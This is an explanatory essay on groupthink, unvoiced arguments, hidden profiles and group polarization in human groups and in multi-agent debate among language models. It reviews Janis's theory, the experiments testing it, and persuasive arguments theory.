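# Groupthink and convergence on the arguments that happen to be raised in deliberation among people and AI agents

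## How discussion narrows what a group examines

In deliberation, several agents exchange positions and reasons before a decision. Juries, company boards, panels of judges and expert committees all deliberate. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models (AI systems that produce text in reply to text) read and respond to one another before settling on a final answer. Deliberation is meant to raise more considerations than any one participant could alone, and sometimes it does. But a group can only weigh what somebody says, and much of what its members know may never come up.

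Irving Janis, the psychologist who popularized the term "groupthink", used it for poor decisions caused by a cohesive group's striving for agreement. People often apply it more broadly to any failure of this sort, but groups that aren't striving for agreement, including groups of software agents, can also fail to raise good arguments.

### Why groups talk before deciding

The philosopher John Rawls called discussion "a way of combining information and enlarging the range of arguments", a line the legal scholar Sunstein quotes as the standard view in *Deliberative Trouble* (2000). Sunstein's *Group Judgments* (2005) distinguishes three ways a group might do better than its average member. One member may know the answer and convince the rest, the members may each hold a piece of the answer and combine them, or the discussion may produce an idea that no member had beforehand.

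*The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (Estlund and Landemore, 2018) illustrates these gains with the jury in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which no juror begins with the whole case for acquittal. One juror shows that anyone can buy a knife like the supposedly unusual murder weapon. Another, who grew up in a violent neighbourhood, explains how people actually handle such a knife, which casts doubt on an eyewitness's account. The jurors then conclude from marks on the side of the eyewitness's nose that she normally wears glasses.

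A group could also vote without discussion. The Condorcet Jury Theorem, an eighteenth-century result, gives some support to this. If every voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters judge independently, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. However, a vote collects only conclusions. Deliberation also lets members share their reasons, but it removes the independence that the theorem requires.

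Groups also have other reasons to talk. Members may accept a decision more readily if they had a say in it, and that can have value even when the decision is no better. The question here is only whether discussion helps a group find the right answer, where there is one.

### How language models debate

Multi-agent debate is a procedure in which several language-model agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise over rounds, after which a vote or a consensus yields the final answer. It goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. A typical debate runs as follows:

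1. Each agent receives the question and writes an answer, with its reasoning, before seeing any other answer.
2. The program running the debate copies the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt (the text that the model receives) and asks for an updated response.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may keep, correct or abandon its old one.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the agents agree or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

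Steps 2 and 3 make up one round of debate. Du and colleagues mostly ran two rounds with three agents, usually copies of a single model. One version of the agents' instructions ends with "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response".

In one worked example, two agents are asked how many gems are in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent sets up a muddled equation and answers 225. The other finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After reading that solution, the first agent corrects its count of rubies but gets the emeralds wrong, and answers 560. In the next round it agrees with 595 without redoing the sum. The exchange led it to the correct answer, but it could have written much the same final message if the other agent had been wrong.

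Irving, Christiano and Amodei had earlier proposed an AI safety method, also called debate, in which agents argue before a human judge, who decides. In the procedure of Du and colleagues, the debaters have to persuade each other, and no outside judge decides.

### Four members and seven arguments

A group's argument pool is all the arguments and facts that at least one member holds before discussion starts. Those that a member states to the group become voiced arguments, and the rest are unvoiced.

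Suppose four group members must choose between options A and B. All four know the same three arguments for A (A1, A2 and A3). Each member also knows one argument for B that nobody else knows. The first member knows B1, the second B2, and so on up to B4. All seven arguments are sound and carry equal weight, so the better option is the one with more arguments for it.

Each member alone counts three to one for A. The full pool counts four to three for B.

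If the group votes without talking, A wins unanimously. This is the wrong result, and it happens because the vote counts the same arguments several times. The four private tallies add up to twelve points for A and four for B, since all four members know each argument for A but only one member knows each argument for B. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call this failure "overcounting widespread evidence". More voters of the same kind would not help, because each would bring another copy of A1, A2 and A3, so in this example the group can reach B only by talking.

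It takes a lot of talking. The table is based on the assumptions that everyone hears, accepts and remembers whatever the others say, and that members with a tied count abstain.

| Arguments for B voiced | Count of each member who has spoken up for B | Count of each member who has not | Result of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (no such member) | 3 to 1 for A | A, by 4 to 0 |
| One | 3 to 1 for A | 3 to 2 for A | A, by 4 to 0 |
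| Two | 3 to 2 for A | 3 to 3 | A, by 2 to 0 |
| Three | 3 to 3 | 4 to 3 for B | B, by 1 to 0 |
| Four | 4 to 3 for B | (no such member) | B, by 4 to 0 |

So a group can discuss half of the arguments its members know for B and still choose A. Every member will see that B is better only if the group discusses all four arguments.

None of the members who choose A along the way has made a mistake in reasoning. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, each piece of evidence is a number, positive if it supports one option and negative if it supports the other. A member adds up the numbers she has and chooses by the sign of the total. With +1 for each argument for A and −1 for each argument for B, every member starts with a total of 3 − 1 = +2, while the total for the whole pool is 3 − 4 = −1. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that a member who follows this rule has the best chance of being right that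 her information allows, assuming that the two options are equally likely to be correct at the outset and that the pieces of evidence are independent and equally reliable. The result also holds for the opinions that members form after deliberation. Sunstein, in his earlier essay, also considers it rational for people to shift their views when the most numerous and convincing arguments they hear favour a shift. A member who is open only to good arguments can therefore reason well and still end up wrong, because she hears only some of the good arguments.

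A careful member could also draw conclusions from what she has not heard, but only if she knew something about how the arguments are distributed. If she knew that each of her colleagues had one argument for B that they had not mentioned, she could work out the right answer without hearing any of those arguments. Dietrich and Spiekermann's model excludes such clues by assuming that who holds which evidence reveals nothing about where the evidence points. Real groups may offer such clues, but they are weak, because a colleague who has not mentioned B3 looks the same as one who has nothing to add.

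### Agreement and accuracy

Convergence means that members' positions become more alike, whether or not they become more accurate. People can easily mistake it for progress. For example, four people might put the chance that B is the better option at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, then all settle on 50 percent after talking. They now agree, but their average estimate is still 50 percent.

Researchers dispute whether debate among language models does any better than this in principle. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theoretical results from 2025. Hu and colleagues prove that debate converges to the truth if it starts from a correct seed. Choi and colleagues argue that among similar agents who all hear each other equally, beliefs follow a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present one. Individual debates may then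 improve or worsen the answer, but on average they do neither. Both results can be correct because they rest on different assumptions, and which one applies depends on which assumptions fit a given debate.

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) suggests why agents may converge on a mistake. In its model, an agent infers an underlying idea from the question and the responses it reads, then answers in line with that idea. Each response multiplies the weight of the ideas that fit it. If a response is twice as likely under one idea as under its rival, reading it doubles the odds of the first idea, and reading three such responses multiplies the odds by eight. This would be sensible if the three responses were independent evidence, but three copies of one model repeating one argument are closer to a single piece of evidence. Estornell and Liu prove that as similar responses accumulate,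 the idea they share comes to determine the next answer entirely, outweighing both the minority's responses and the question itself. When that idea is a misconception from common training data, adding more agents is unlikely to help. *Who Convinced Whom* (2026) concludes that further agreeing answers may reflect one judgement spreading through the group rather than independent support for it.

For this reason, some researchers score agreement and correctness separately. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes how often agents reach consensus, how often the final majority vote is correct, and how often a consensus is correct. If a team agrees on nine questions out of ten and is right on six of those nine, its consensus rate is 90 percent, but only two thirds of its agreements are correct. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also measures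 the oracle gap, the difference between how often at least one agent produced the right answer and how often the team's final answer was right. A large gap means that the team often failed to adopt a right answer that one of its agents had produced.

Even the oracle gap would not detect the failure in the example of the four members, because it measures only answers. No member starts with the correct answer, B, so the group cannot lose it during discussion. The group fails because it doesn't use the arguments its members have.

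### How an argument goes unexamined

Sunstein and Hastie (2008), in *Four Failures of Deliberating Groups*, classify the failures of discussion by their results, such as groups ending up more extreme than their members were, or shared information crowding out unshared information. They trace all of these failures to the signals people take from what others say, to concern for reputation, or to both. Classifying failures by where an individual argument got lost gives a somewhat different list, since arguments can go missing without pressure from anyone.

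First, the group may not have the argument at all. If the fourth member had never come across B4, the pool would be tied at three to three, and the group could not learn that B is better even if everyone shared every argument they had. Groups of like-minded people run this risk, and so do copies of one language model, which have all learned from the same training data.

A member may also know an argument and not mention it. The first member knows B1, but the conversation is about A1, A2 and A3, which everyone recognizes and can add to. She may think her point is minor or that the others already know it, or the meeting may end before she gets to it. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. The shared information favours the wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling its unshared information.

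A member may also choose to keep an argument to herself out of deference, and Sunstein's *Group Judgments* describes two forms of this. She may take the others' confidence as evidence that they know better, and conclude that B1 must have a flaw she cannot see. Or she may still believe in B1 but stay quiet because she fears disapproval. The two cases look the same from the outside, but only in the second is she hiding a view she still holds.

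An argument can also come too late to affect the decision. If all four members announce that they favour A before anyone gives reasons, whoever later raises B1 has to argue against a position the whole group has publicly taken. Many multi-agent debates stop as soon as the agents agree, a rule that *From Debate to Decision* (2026) criticizes as unsafe because agents may agree on a wrong answer. In the example, all four members answer A at the outset, so a program that applied this rule from the start would end the debate before any agent had read another's reasoning.

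Finally, a group may drop an argument after a member raises it. For example, the second member states B2, but nobody takes it up, and the summary on which the group later votes omits it. In the version of debate that Estornell and Liu describe, each agent sees only the question and the previous round's answers. If every agent leaves B2 out of its next answer, B2 is lost from the debate even though nobody has refuted it. This differs from rejecting an argument after examining it, which is one purpose of deliberation.

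These cases call for different remedies. A secret ballot may help a member who is afraid to speak, but it will not produce an argument that nobody has thought of. A longer meeting helps little if each new summary leaves out the same point.

A group's agenda, meaning the set of options or propositions it considers and the order in which it decides them, may also settle the matter before any of this happens. Suppose the chair opens by asking whether B deserves a place on the shortlist. Each member counts three to one against it, and they unanimously strike B off. They may then speak freely, but B1 to B4 no longer bear on any open question.

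## What groupthink means and how well it has held up

Janis's theory of groupthink is one explanation of why group members keep good arguments to themselves. The writer William H. Whyte coined the word in *Fortune* magazine in 1952. Janis introduced his theory in a magazine article in 1971 and developed it in books of 1972 and 1982. He modelled the term on "doublethink", from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and meant it to sound sinister. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) recounts that people have since blamed groupthink for the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the invasion of Iraq and the British government's response to Covid-19. The theory is much narrower than this usage, and the evidence supports some parts of it far better than others.

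### Janis's theory

Janis defined groupthink in 1972 as the way people think when they are deeply involved in a close-knit group and their "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action" (quoted in Aldag and Fuller's *Beyond Fiasco*, 1993). A group meets this definition only if its members' wish to stay united gets in the way of judging the options, so agreement or a bad result alone is not enough.

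Janis described a causal chain. Certain antecedent conditions lead members to seek agreement, which produces a set of symptoms. Defects in the group's decision-making follow, and these make success unlikely. He named seven antecedents:

- **Cohesion.** The group must be at least moderately cohesive. Janis thought this necessary for groupthink, but not sufficient.
- **Structural faults.** The group has little contact with outsiders, no tradition of impartial leadership and no norms that require methodical procedures, and its members share similar backgrounds and ideology.
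- **A provocative situation.** Members face an external threat and have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Their self-esteem is also temporarily low, because of recent failures, a task that seems too difficult, or a choice with no morally acceptable option.

Of the eight symptoms, self-censorship, the illusion of unanimity and mindguards bear most directly on unvoiced arguments.

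| Symptom | What happens | Does it keep arguments unvoiced? |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Members feel sure that things will turn out well | Not directly |
| Belief in the group's morality | Members don't question whether their plan is right | Not directly |
| Collective rationalization | Members explain away warnings | No, the group has heard the warning and discounts it |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | Members see opponents as weak, evil or stupid | Not directly |
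| Self-censorship | Members keep their doubts to themselves | Yes |
| Illusion of unanimity | Members take silence for agreement | Yes, because a doubter thinks she is alone |
| Pressure on dissenters | Members treat an objector as disloyal | Partly, because it discourages further objections |
| Mindguards | Some members shield the group from unwelcome information | Yes |

These symptoms can reinforce each other. If one member censors herself, the others count her as a supporter, which makes the next doubter more likely to think that nobody shares his view.

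Janis predicted seven defects. The group considers too few alternatives and too few of its objectives. It searches poorly for information and uses what it finds selectively. It doesn't re-examine the option it prefers or the options it has rejected, and it makes no contingency plans.

Researchers disagree about how much of this chain an investigator must find before calling something groupthink. Janis wrote in 1989 that "practically all the symptoms" must be present, along with the antecedents and the defects. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) distinguish a strict reading, on which groupthink occurs only when all the antecedents are present, from an additive reading, on which it grows stronger as antecedents accumulate. They found no published evidence for either and thought the evidence more consistent with a liberal reading, on which the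 outcome depends on the particular combination of antecedents in each situation. The liberal reading is harder to refute, because almost any mixture of results is compatible with it.

### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, Cuban exiles backed by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) invaded Cuba at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. They failed within days. President Kennedy's new administration had taken over the plan, which was begun under President Eisenhower. According to Janis, Kennedy's advisers accepted it uncritically and did not challenge the CIA's false assumptions that Castro's air force was ineffective, that his army was weak and that he could not put down an uprising.

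Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, and Senator William Fulbright both tried to object, but the group carried on. Schlesinger then played down his doubts, which Janis counted as self-censorship. Janis's example of a mindguard was the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, who told Schlesinger not to push the matter further because the president had made up his mind.

Twenty-five years after Janis first published the theory, Roderick Kramer of Stanford University re-examined the case using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis did not have. He concluded that much of the new evidence did not support Janis's account. Kennedy had sought more advice from outside his circle than Janis suggested, and relied on his own reading of the situation more than on any consensus among his advisers. According to Turner and Pratkanis, Kramer suggested that other motives,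 such as holding on to political power, may be at work in government. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, a 1998 article, attributes the decision to a "runaway norm" among the advisers.

Kramer's evidence weakens the claim that striving for unanimity caused the invasion, but it does not show that every doubt was heard. A president who decides alone still depends on what his advisers tell him, so Schlesinger's silence could have mattered even if the group itself decided nothing.

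Janis seems to have assumed that members of groupthink groups mostly come to hold the shared position privately, which is called internalization. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that Clark McCauley reanalyzed Janis's own case descriptions to look for this. McCauley found internalization in four of six groupthink decisions. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, he found withholding, meaning that members went along in public while privately disagreeing.

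### Experiments on leadership and cohesion

Janis built his theory largely on decisions that had gone wrong, which cannot show whether cohesion made the difference. In 1977, Matie Flowers tested whether it did by having teams of undergraduates play school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep discipline. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained each team's leader either to be open to suggestions or to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision. She also gave every member some facts that nobody else had.

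Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no detectable difference. Flowers suggested that Janis's theory might need to drop cohesion as a critical variable.

Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment asked teams of students to decide in what order a business should lay off six employees. Only the cohesive teams had worked together on class projects before. Teams with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions than teams whose leaders encouraged participation. When a directive leader announced a preference early, the team tended to accept it. Yet members expressed less private agreement with the directive leader's solution, which suggests that some of them were withholding their disagreement. Contrary to Janis's prediction, members of the less cohesive teams kept more facts to themselves.

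Flowers and Leana could each count the facts that group members had but did not mention. Esser recommends this count as an objective measure of self-censorship, which is otherwise hard to observe. However, the count does not show whether a student left out a fact because she feared the leader's reaction or because she thought it unimportant. The two experiments therefore measured how much information went unmentioned, which includes more than self-censorship in Janis's sense.

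Aldag and Fuller accept that directive leadership has the most consistent support of any antecedent of groupthink, but they point out that some of the supporting findings are close to true by definition. If a leader promotes one view and prevents the group from exploring others, the group will obviously examine fewer alternatives. It would be more informative to show that the group also makes a worse decision. Turner and Pratkanis note that few experiments have shown this, and that studies of cohesion and leadership style found no harm to performance.

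Turner, Pratkanis and two colleagues came closer in 1992. To create cohesion, they had members discuss their similarities and wear group labels. To create a threat, they told some groups that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as Janis would expect, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat. Cohesive groups also again reported less self-censorship, contrary to Janis's theory. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions if they had an excuse for possible failure. This fits Turner and Pratkanis's view of groupthink as an attempt by members to protect a positive image of their group.

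The most comprehensive test that Aldag discusses, by Won-Woo Park in 2000, gave the theory even less support. Park had participants role-play a decision-making scenario and tested 23 relationships that the theory predicts. Only two were significant in the predicted direction, and seven were significant in the opposite direction. Park concluded that Janis's predictions were "only partially correct", which Aldag considers far too generous.

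### Tests on historical cases

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so historical decisions remain an important source of evidence. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied ten such decisions, seven that Janis had analysed and three that he had suggested as candidates. They recorded how particular books and articles portrayed each decision using a Q-sort, in which a rater arranges a fixed set of statements by how well they describe the group. They compared the results with idealised patterns of groupthink, other kinds of poor decision-making, and careful decision-making.

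The comparison supported Janis's classification of all seven of his cases, five as groupthink and two as careful decisions. Of the three candidates, only Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany matched the groupthink pattern. The other two were American military rescue missions, one for the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and one for the hostages in Iran.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's chain. They found strong links from structural and procedural faults to agreement-seeking, from agreement-seeking to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to defective decisions. The links from cohesion and from a provocative situation to agreement-seeking were weak.

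Hindsight could have influenced these results. The source books were written by people who knew how each decision had turned out, and Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know of a bad outcome infer a bad process. But hindsight cannot explain all of these results, because Tetlock and colleagues did not classify the attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran as groupthink, even though it failed badly.

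McCauley found that all eight decisions he examined came from cohesive groups, although only six involved groupthink. Cohesion therefore could not distinguish the good decisions from the bad ones. This does not contradict Janis, who never claimed that cohesion was sufficient for groupthink. Experiments like Flowers's are a greater problem for his theory, because in them a closed leader narrowed the discussion among strangers as well as among friends.

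Esser's 1998 review covered the historical work and eleven laboratory studies. In both, cohesion was a poor predictor of groupthink, while leadership and decision procedures had better support. Other parts of the theory had hardly any evidence for or against them. For example, only one laboratory study had tested the effect of isolating a group from outsiders, and its results were mixed.

The symptoms of groupthink were also hard to measure. Esser describes a commercial questionnaire with a separate scale for each of the eight symptoms. The reliability of these scales, or how consistently the questions on each one go together, ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. If researchers cannot measure the symptoms separately, a failure to find the predicted pattern may be due to the questionnaire as much as the theory. Esser thought it was too early to judge groupthink, and saw its main value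 in the research it had stimulated.

### Baron's critique and the replies

In 2005, the psychologist Robert Baron argued that the symptoms are common, that groups can develop them without Janis's antecedents, and that the antecedents often fail even to make them stronger. His "ubiquity model" instead attributes the symptoms to social identification (members see themselves as part of the group), salient norms, and low self-efficacy (members doubt their ability to handle the task). An ordinary committee can meet these conditions even if it faces no crisis and its members aren't close.

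Baron's view fits the experiments better than Janis's does, but it makes groupthink less useful as an explanation. If most groups censor themselves and put pressure on dissenters, finding these symptoms in a group whose decision failed is weak evidence that they caused the failure. An investigator would have to show that the symptoms were more common, or more severe, in failures than in successes. Aldag and Fuller had already made a similar objection to researchers who accept a few symptoms as proof of groupthink. They argued that confidence in a decision and pressure to reach consensus occur in many groups and may even be beneficial.

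Defenders of the theory had answered earlier versions of these criticisms before Baron wrote. One reply is that most experiments created the wrong kind of cohesion. Turner and her colleagues argued that members have to perceive themselves as a group, which putting friends together doesn't guarantee. This is reasonable, but it brings the defence close to Baron's emphasis on social identification.

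Another reply is that laboratory tasks do not reproduce the situation Janis wrote about. His cases involved policymakers under severe stress, whereas the experiments used students and hypothetical or simulated decisions. Aldag and Fuller, who criticize the theory, agree that this limits what the experiments can show. But if only real crises count as a fair test, the evidence has to come from historical cases, where researchers cannot vary one condition at a time.

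Esser defends a looser standard, which treats groupthink as a syndrome that investigators can recognize without finding every symptom. Stereotyping opponents is one symptom, for example, but some groups have no opponents. This standard is sensible, but it departs from the one Janis himself set in 1989. Aldag complains that supporters have "added, deleted, twisted, and transformed groupthink rather than abandon it". That seems too harsh on the research about leadership, which has produced fairly consistent results, but it is a fair description of how supporters have treated cohesion.

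### Groupthink, conformity and the Abilene paradox

Suppose five strangers have to choose a venue for an event. One names a hotel, the others say it sounds fine, and the discussion ends within a minute. They have considered only one option, which is one of the defects Janis predicted. But they are not a cohesive group, and perhaps nobody held back a doubt for the sake of unity. They may not care much about the venue, or they may assume that the first speaker knows the area. If so, they have converged without groupthink. Urging them to voice objections would achieve little if they have none, but asking each of them for another venue might help.

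Suppose a close-knit team of engineers hears every objection anyone can think of, checks the evidence carefully, and chooses a design that fails. The team is cohesive and the outcome is bad, but no wish for unity interfered with the discussion. The engineers may have lacked a crucial fact or misjudged the evidence. Calling this groupthink would make the word a label for any process that precedes a failure, a usage that Aldag rightly describes as tautological.

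Real cases are harder to classify because an investigator has to reconstruct what members held back. A 1984 analysis of the attempted hostage rescue in Iran found all eight symptoms of groupthink, while Tetlock and colleagues found that the case did not fit the pattern. Esser finds Tetlock and colleagues more persuasive because the earlier analysis was more casual. He also describes a study of the jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. The study found most of Janis's antecedents but none of the symptoms, and attributed their absence to the jury's methodical procedures.

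Conformity is a broader idea than groupthink. A person conforms when she changes what she says or believes to match others, and she may do this even among strangers, as participants did in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Groupthink also requires a cohesive group whose striving for agreement damages its decision. *Testing the groupthink model* describes a laboratory study that found no support for the idea that groups of people with a general tendency to conform are especially prone to groupthink, as they should be if that tendency were enough to cause it. The study did find that groups whose leaders promoted a solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided more quickly.

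In the Abilene paradox, a group does something its members privately do not want, because each believes the others want it. The management scholar Jerry Harvey named it in 1974 after a family outing in Texas. On a hot afternoon, his father-in-law suggested driving to Abilene for dinner, and everyone agreed. After a long and unpleasant trip, they discovered that none of them had wanted to go. His father-in-law had suggested it only because he thought the others were bored.

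A secret ballot helps to distinguish these cases. Harvey's family would have voted to stay at home, because the majority in favour of the trip was imaginary. In ordinary conformity, the majority is often real, and a ballot might reveal only a few dissenters. In groupthink as Janis mostly understood it, members have come to believe in the plan, so they might approve it in secret too. But the illusion of unanimity, one of his eight symptoms, also led the family to go to Abilene. Groupthink and the Abilene paradox can overlap when members of a cohesive group doubt the plan but keep their doubts to themselves, as McCauley thought some of Kennedy's advisers did.

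### Groups of language models

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GILCID*, investigated whether groupthink emerges when language-model agents make decisions together. Drawing on Janis's theory and on experiments with people, they proposed five quantitative metrics covering groupthink and three phenomena that often accompany it: group polarization, in which discussion moves a group towards a more extreme position; the spiral of silence, in which people who think they are in the minority speak less, which makes their side look even smaller; and pressure to conform.

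The spiral of silence, pressure to conform and group polarization only partly match Janis's symptoms of groupthink. The spiral of silence resembles self-censorship combined with an illusion of unanimity, and pressure to conform is close to the pressure on dissenters he described. Group polarization is not on his list, and none of the three corresponds to mindguards or to a belief in the group's morality.

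Lin and colleagues report that the agents showed "human-like groupthink dynamics", with systematic shifts in their decisions and the positions they expressed. These dynamics depended on the type of task, the size of the group and the presence of authority within it. Lin and colleagues also propose two ways to reduce the harmful effects without retraining the models.

Such shifts are evidence that interaction changes agents' answers, but they do not establish groupthink in Janis's sense, which also requires a cohesive group striving for agreement. It is unclear what cohesion would mean for language models. A researcher could tell agents that they are old friends, much as Flowers compared friends with strangers, and see whether their answers change. A change would show that the instruction has an effect, but not that the agents value belonging to the group. Telling agents that they are stressed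 or have low self-esteem would raise the same problem.

AI agents can also converge without anything like cohesion. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI systems, describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which individually unbiased agents developed a strong shared bias after interacting. The review concludes that improving individual models does little to prevent such failures, and that it is more effective to change who interacts with whom, how diverse the agents are, and how the exchange proceeds.

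Janis's structural faults apply to AI agents much more easily than cohesion does. Copies of one model are an extreme case of a homogeneous group. A designer can give one agent authority over the others, cut the group off from outside information, or leave out any step that requires it to compare alternatives. Leadership and procedure are also the better-supported antecedents in research on people, so this part of the theory may be useful for agents even if the word "groupthink" is not. A researcher could test the role of cohesion by varying only how closely the instructions bind the agents together, then comparing each agent's private answers with those it gives the group. If closer ties neither widened the gap between the two nor made the decisions worse, there would be little reason to call the result groupthink rather than convergence.

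## Arguments that no member brings to the discussion

A group with no pressure to agree can still miss a good argument, because members can only raise arguments they know. Even an open and honest discussion can therefore make everyone more confident without bringing them closer to the right answer.

### Persuasive arguments theory

In 1961, James Stoner found that people favoured riskier choices after discussing them in a group. His participants advised an imaginary person choosing between a safe option with a moderately desirable outcome and a risky one with a very desirable outcome. Myers and Arenson showed in 1972 that groups do not always shift towards risk. They tend to move further in whichever direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*,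 report that more than 200 studies have found this effect in groups whose members all lean the same way. In one study, French students who liked President de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after discussing them.

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur attributed polarization to the arguments that members hear. According to their persuasive arguments theory, each person knows some of the arguments on an issue, and her attitude reflects the balance of those arguments. In a discussion, she mostly voices arguments for the side she favours. The other members move towards that side when they hear arguments for it that they didn't already know. An argument that everyone already knew changes no one's opinion, because their opinions already reflect it.

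A new argument persuades people only if it also seems valid. Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, therefore studied a message's validity and novelty as separate influences on polarization.

Suppose three committees of three members each are considering whether to close a street to cars. As in the example of the four members, all the arguments are sound and count equally, and a member's total is the number of arguments she knows in favour minus the number she knows against. Every member eventually voices every argument she knows.

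| Committee | What each member knows at the start | Each member's total before discussion | Argument pool | Each member's total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied support | Two arguments for that nobody else knows, and one against that everyone knows | +1 | Six for, one against | +5 |
| Identical knowledge | The same two arguments for and the same one against | +1 | Two for, one against | +1 |
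| Varied opposition | The same two arguments for, and one against that nobody else knows | +1 | Two for, three against | −1 |

All nine people start out mildly in favour, but one committee becomes strongly in favour, one stays mildly in favour, and one changes its mind. The balance of arguments in each committee's pool predicts these outcomes exactly, while the members' opening opinions do not. The committee whose members hold different opposing arguments faces a hidden profile.

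The members of the committee with varied support have all weighed the arguments fairly. Each has learned four sound arguments for closing the street and none against, so she ought to be more confident. In a talk listed in the Tinbergen Institute's *CREED Seminars Amsterdam*, the speaker used a formal version of the theory to reach a similar conclusion, that polarization doesn't necessarily mean people are reasoning badly. But the speaker also argued that novel arguments get too much weight when members' interests conflict or their communication is limited.

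### Limited argument pools

A group that reasons fairly can still reach the wrong answer if its pool of arguments is one-sided. Suppose that residents outside the committee with varied support know eight more arguments against closing the street. Together, the town's residents then know six arguments for closing it and nine against, a total of −3. The committee members started at +1 and finished at +5, so the discussion took them further from the right answer.

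Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, names limited argument pools and social influence as the two main causes of polarization. He expects a group of professors inclined to support affirmative action to become more committed to it after meeting. Likewise, if jurors' individual proposals for punitive damages have a median of $1 million and an average of $1.5 million, he expects the final award to exceed the median, and perhaps the average too. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) describes the same process in a group that tends to oppose immigration. Its members hear many arguments against immigration and fewer for it, and each has probably heard only some of these arguments before.

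The political scientist James Fishkin runs "deliberative polls", in which diverse groups of citizens discuss public issues. These groups do not systematically polarize. Sunstein attributes this to the materials participants receive, which present competing claims on each issue. In ordinary polarization experiments, participants must supply the arguments themselves. The comparison fits the theory, but it does not isolate the effect of the materials, because Fishkin's participants also start with more varied opinions.

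Sunstein sees a difficulty in advising groups to include people with different views. No group can include every view, and deciding which are reasonable enough to include requires some judgement about the question the group is supposed to settle.

### Hearing arguments or learning positions

The main rival to Burnstein and Vinokur's theory is social comparison, which holds that people want to compare well with those around them. The psychologist Roger Brown described virtue in this sense as being "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree". Someone who thinks she supports gun control more than most people do may discover in a discussion that everyone else supports it just as strongly. She then moves further to stay ahead, and if every member does this, the whole group shifts.

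Members of an ordinary discussion learn one another's positions and arguments at the same time, so experimenters separated the two to test each account. Burnstein and Vinokur gave participants new arguments without telling them what the other members thought, and the participants' attitudes still polarized. Other researchers showed participants where others stood, without any discussion, and this also produced polarization. Either process can therefore produce polarization alone, but these experiments do not show how much each contributes when people talk.

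*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports a test on which the theories make opposite predictions. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, each group contained two subgroups of similar size that favoured opposite sides. If people compare themselves with their own side, discussion should push the subgroups apart. If they respond to new arguments, discussion should bring the subgroups closer, because each side should learn more from its opponents. The gap between them shrank greatly, and the ordinary polarization that also occurred was small by comparison. The gap closed less on more popular discussion topics, as persuasive arguments theory would predict if people already know most of the arguments about them.

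This is strong evidence against the simplest version of social comparison. It is less decisive evidence for the explanation based on arguments, since a general wish for consensus would also bring two opposing subgroups together. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) criticizes both theories for not explaining how their mechanisms operate alongside majority influence and pressure towards consensus.

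Some of the evidence for social comparison may reflect what people assume about each other's arguments. People tend to admire choices more extreme than their own, which could come from a wish to outdo the group. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* reports two experiments with 122 students that suggest a different explanation. Participants may have admired extreme choices because they assumed that anyone who made one had persuasive reasons for it. If so, people who learn that a colleague holds a strong view may infer that there are good arguments for it before she has voiced any.

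In 1977, Sanders and Baron proposed a compromise in which social comparison makes people want to shift and arguments make it easier for them to do so. Burnstein and Vinokur rejected this in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, maintaining that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. In a 1986 meta-analysis, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute to polarization, but that arguments tend to have larger effects.

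In later experiments, Hinsz and Davis (1984, *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*) found that both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness mattered. This counts against a version of persuasive arguments theory in which people average the strength of the arguments they know, because ten equally strong arguments have the same average as two. A version in which people add up the arguments, as the committee members did, avoids this problem.

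*Silent minority* found no support for the assumption that new arguments persuade more than familiar ones. Participants read three favourable and six unfavourable pieces of information about Donald Trump, then joined an online chat in which most people viewed him negatively. The other people in the chat, who were working for the experimenters, discussed either information that participants had just read or information that was new to them. However, many participants would already have had firm opinions about Trump, and a few more facts may matter less to them than to people considering an unfamiliar question.

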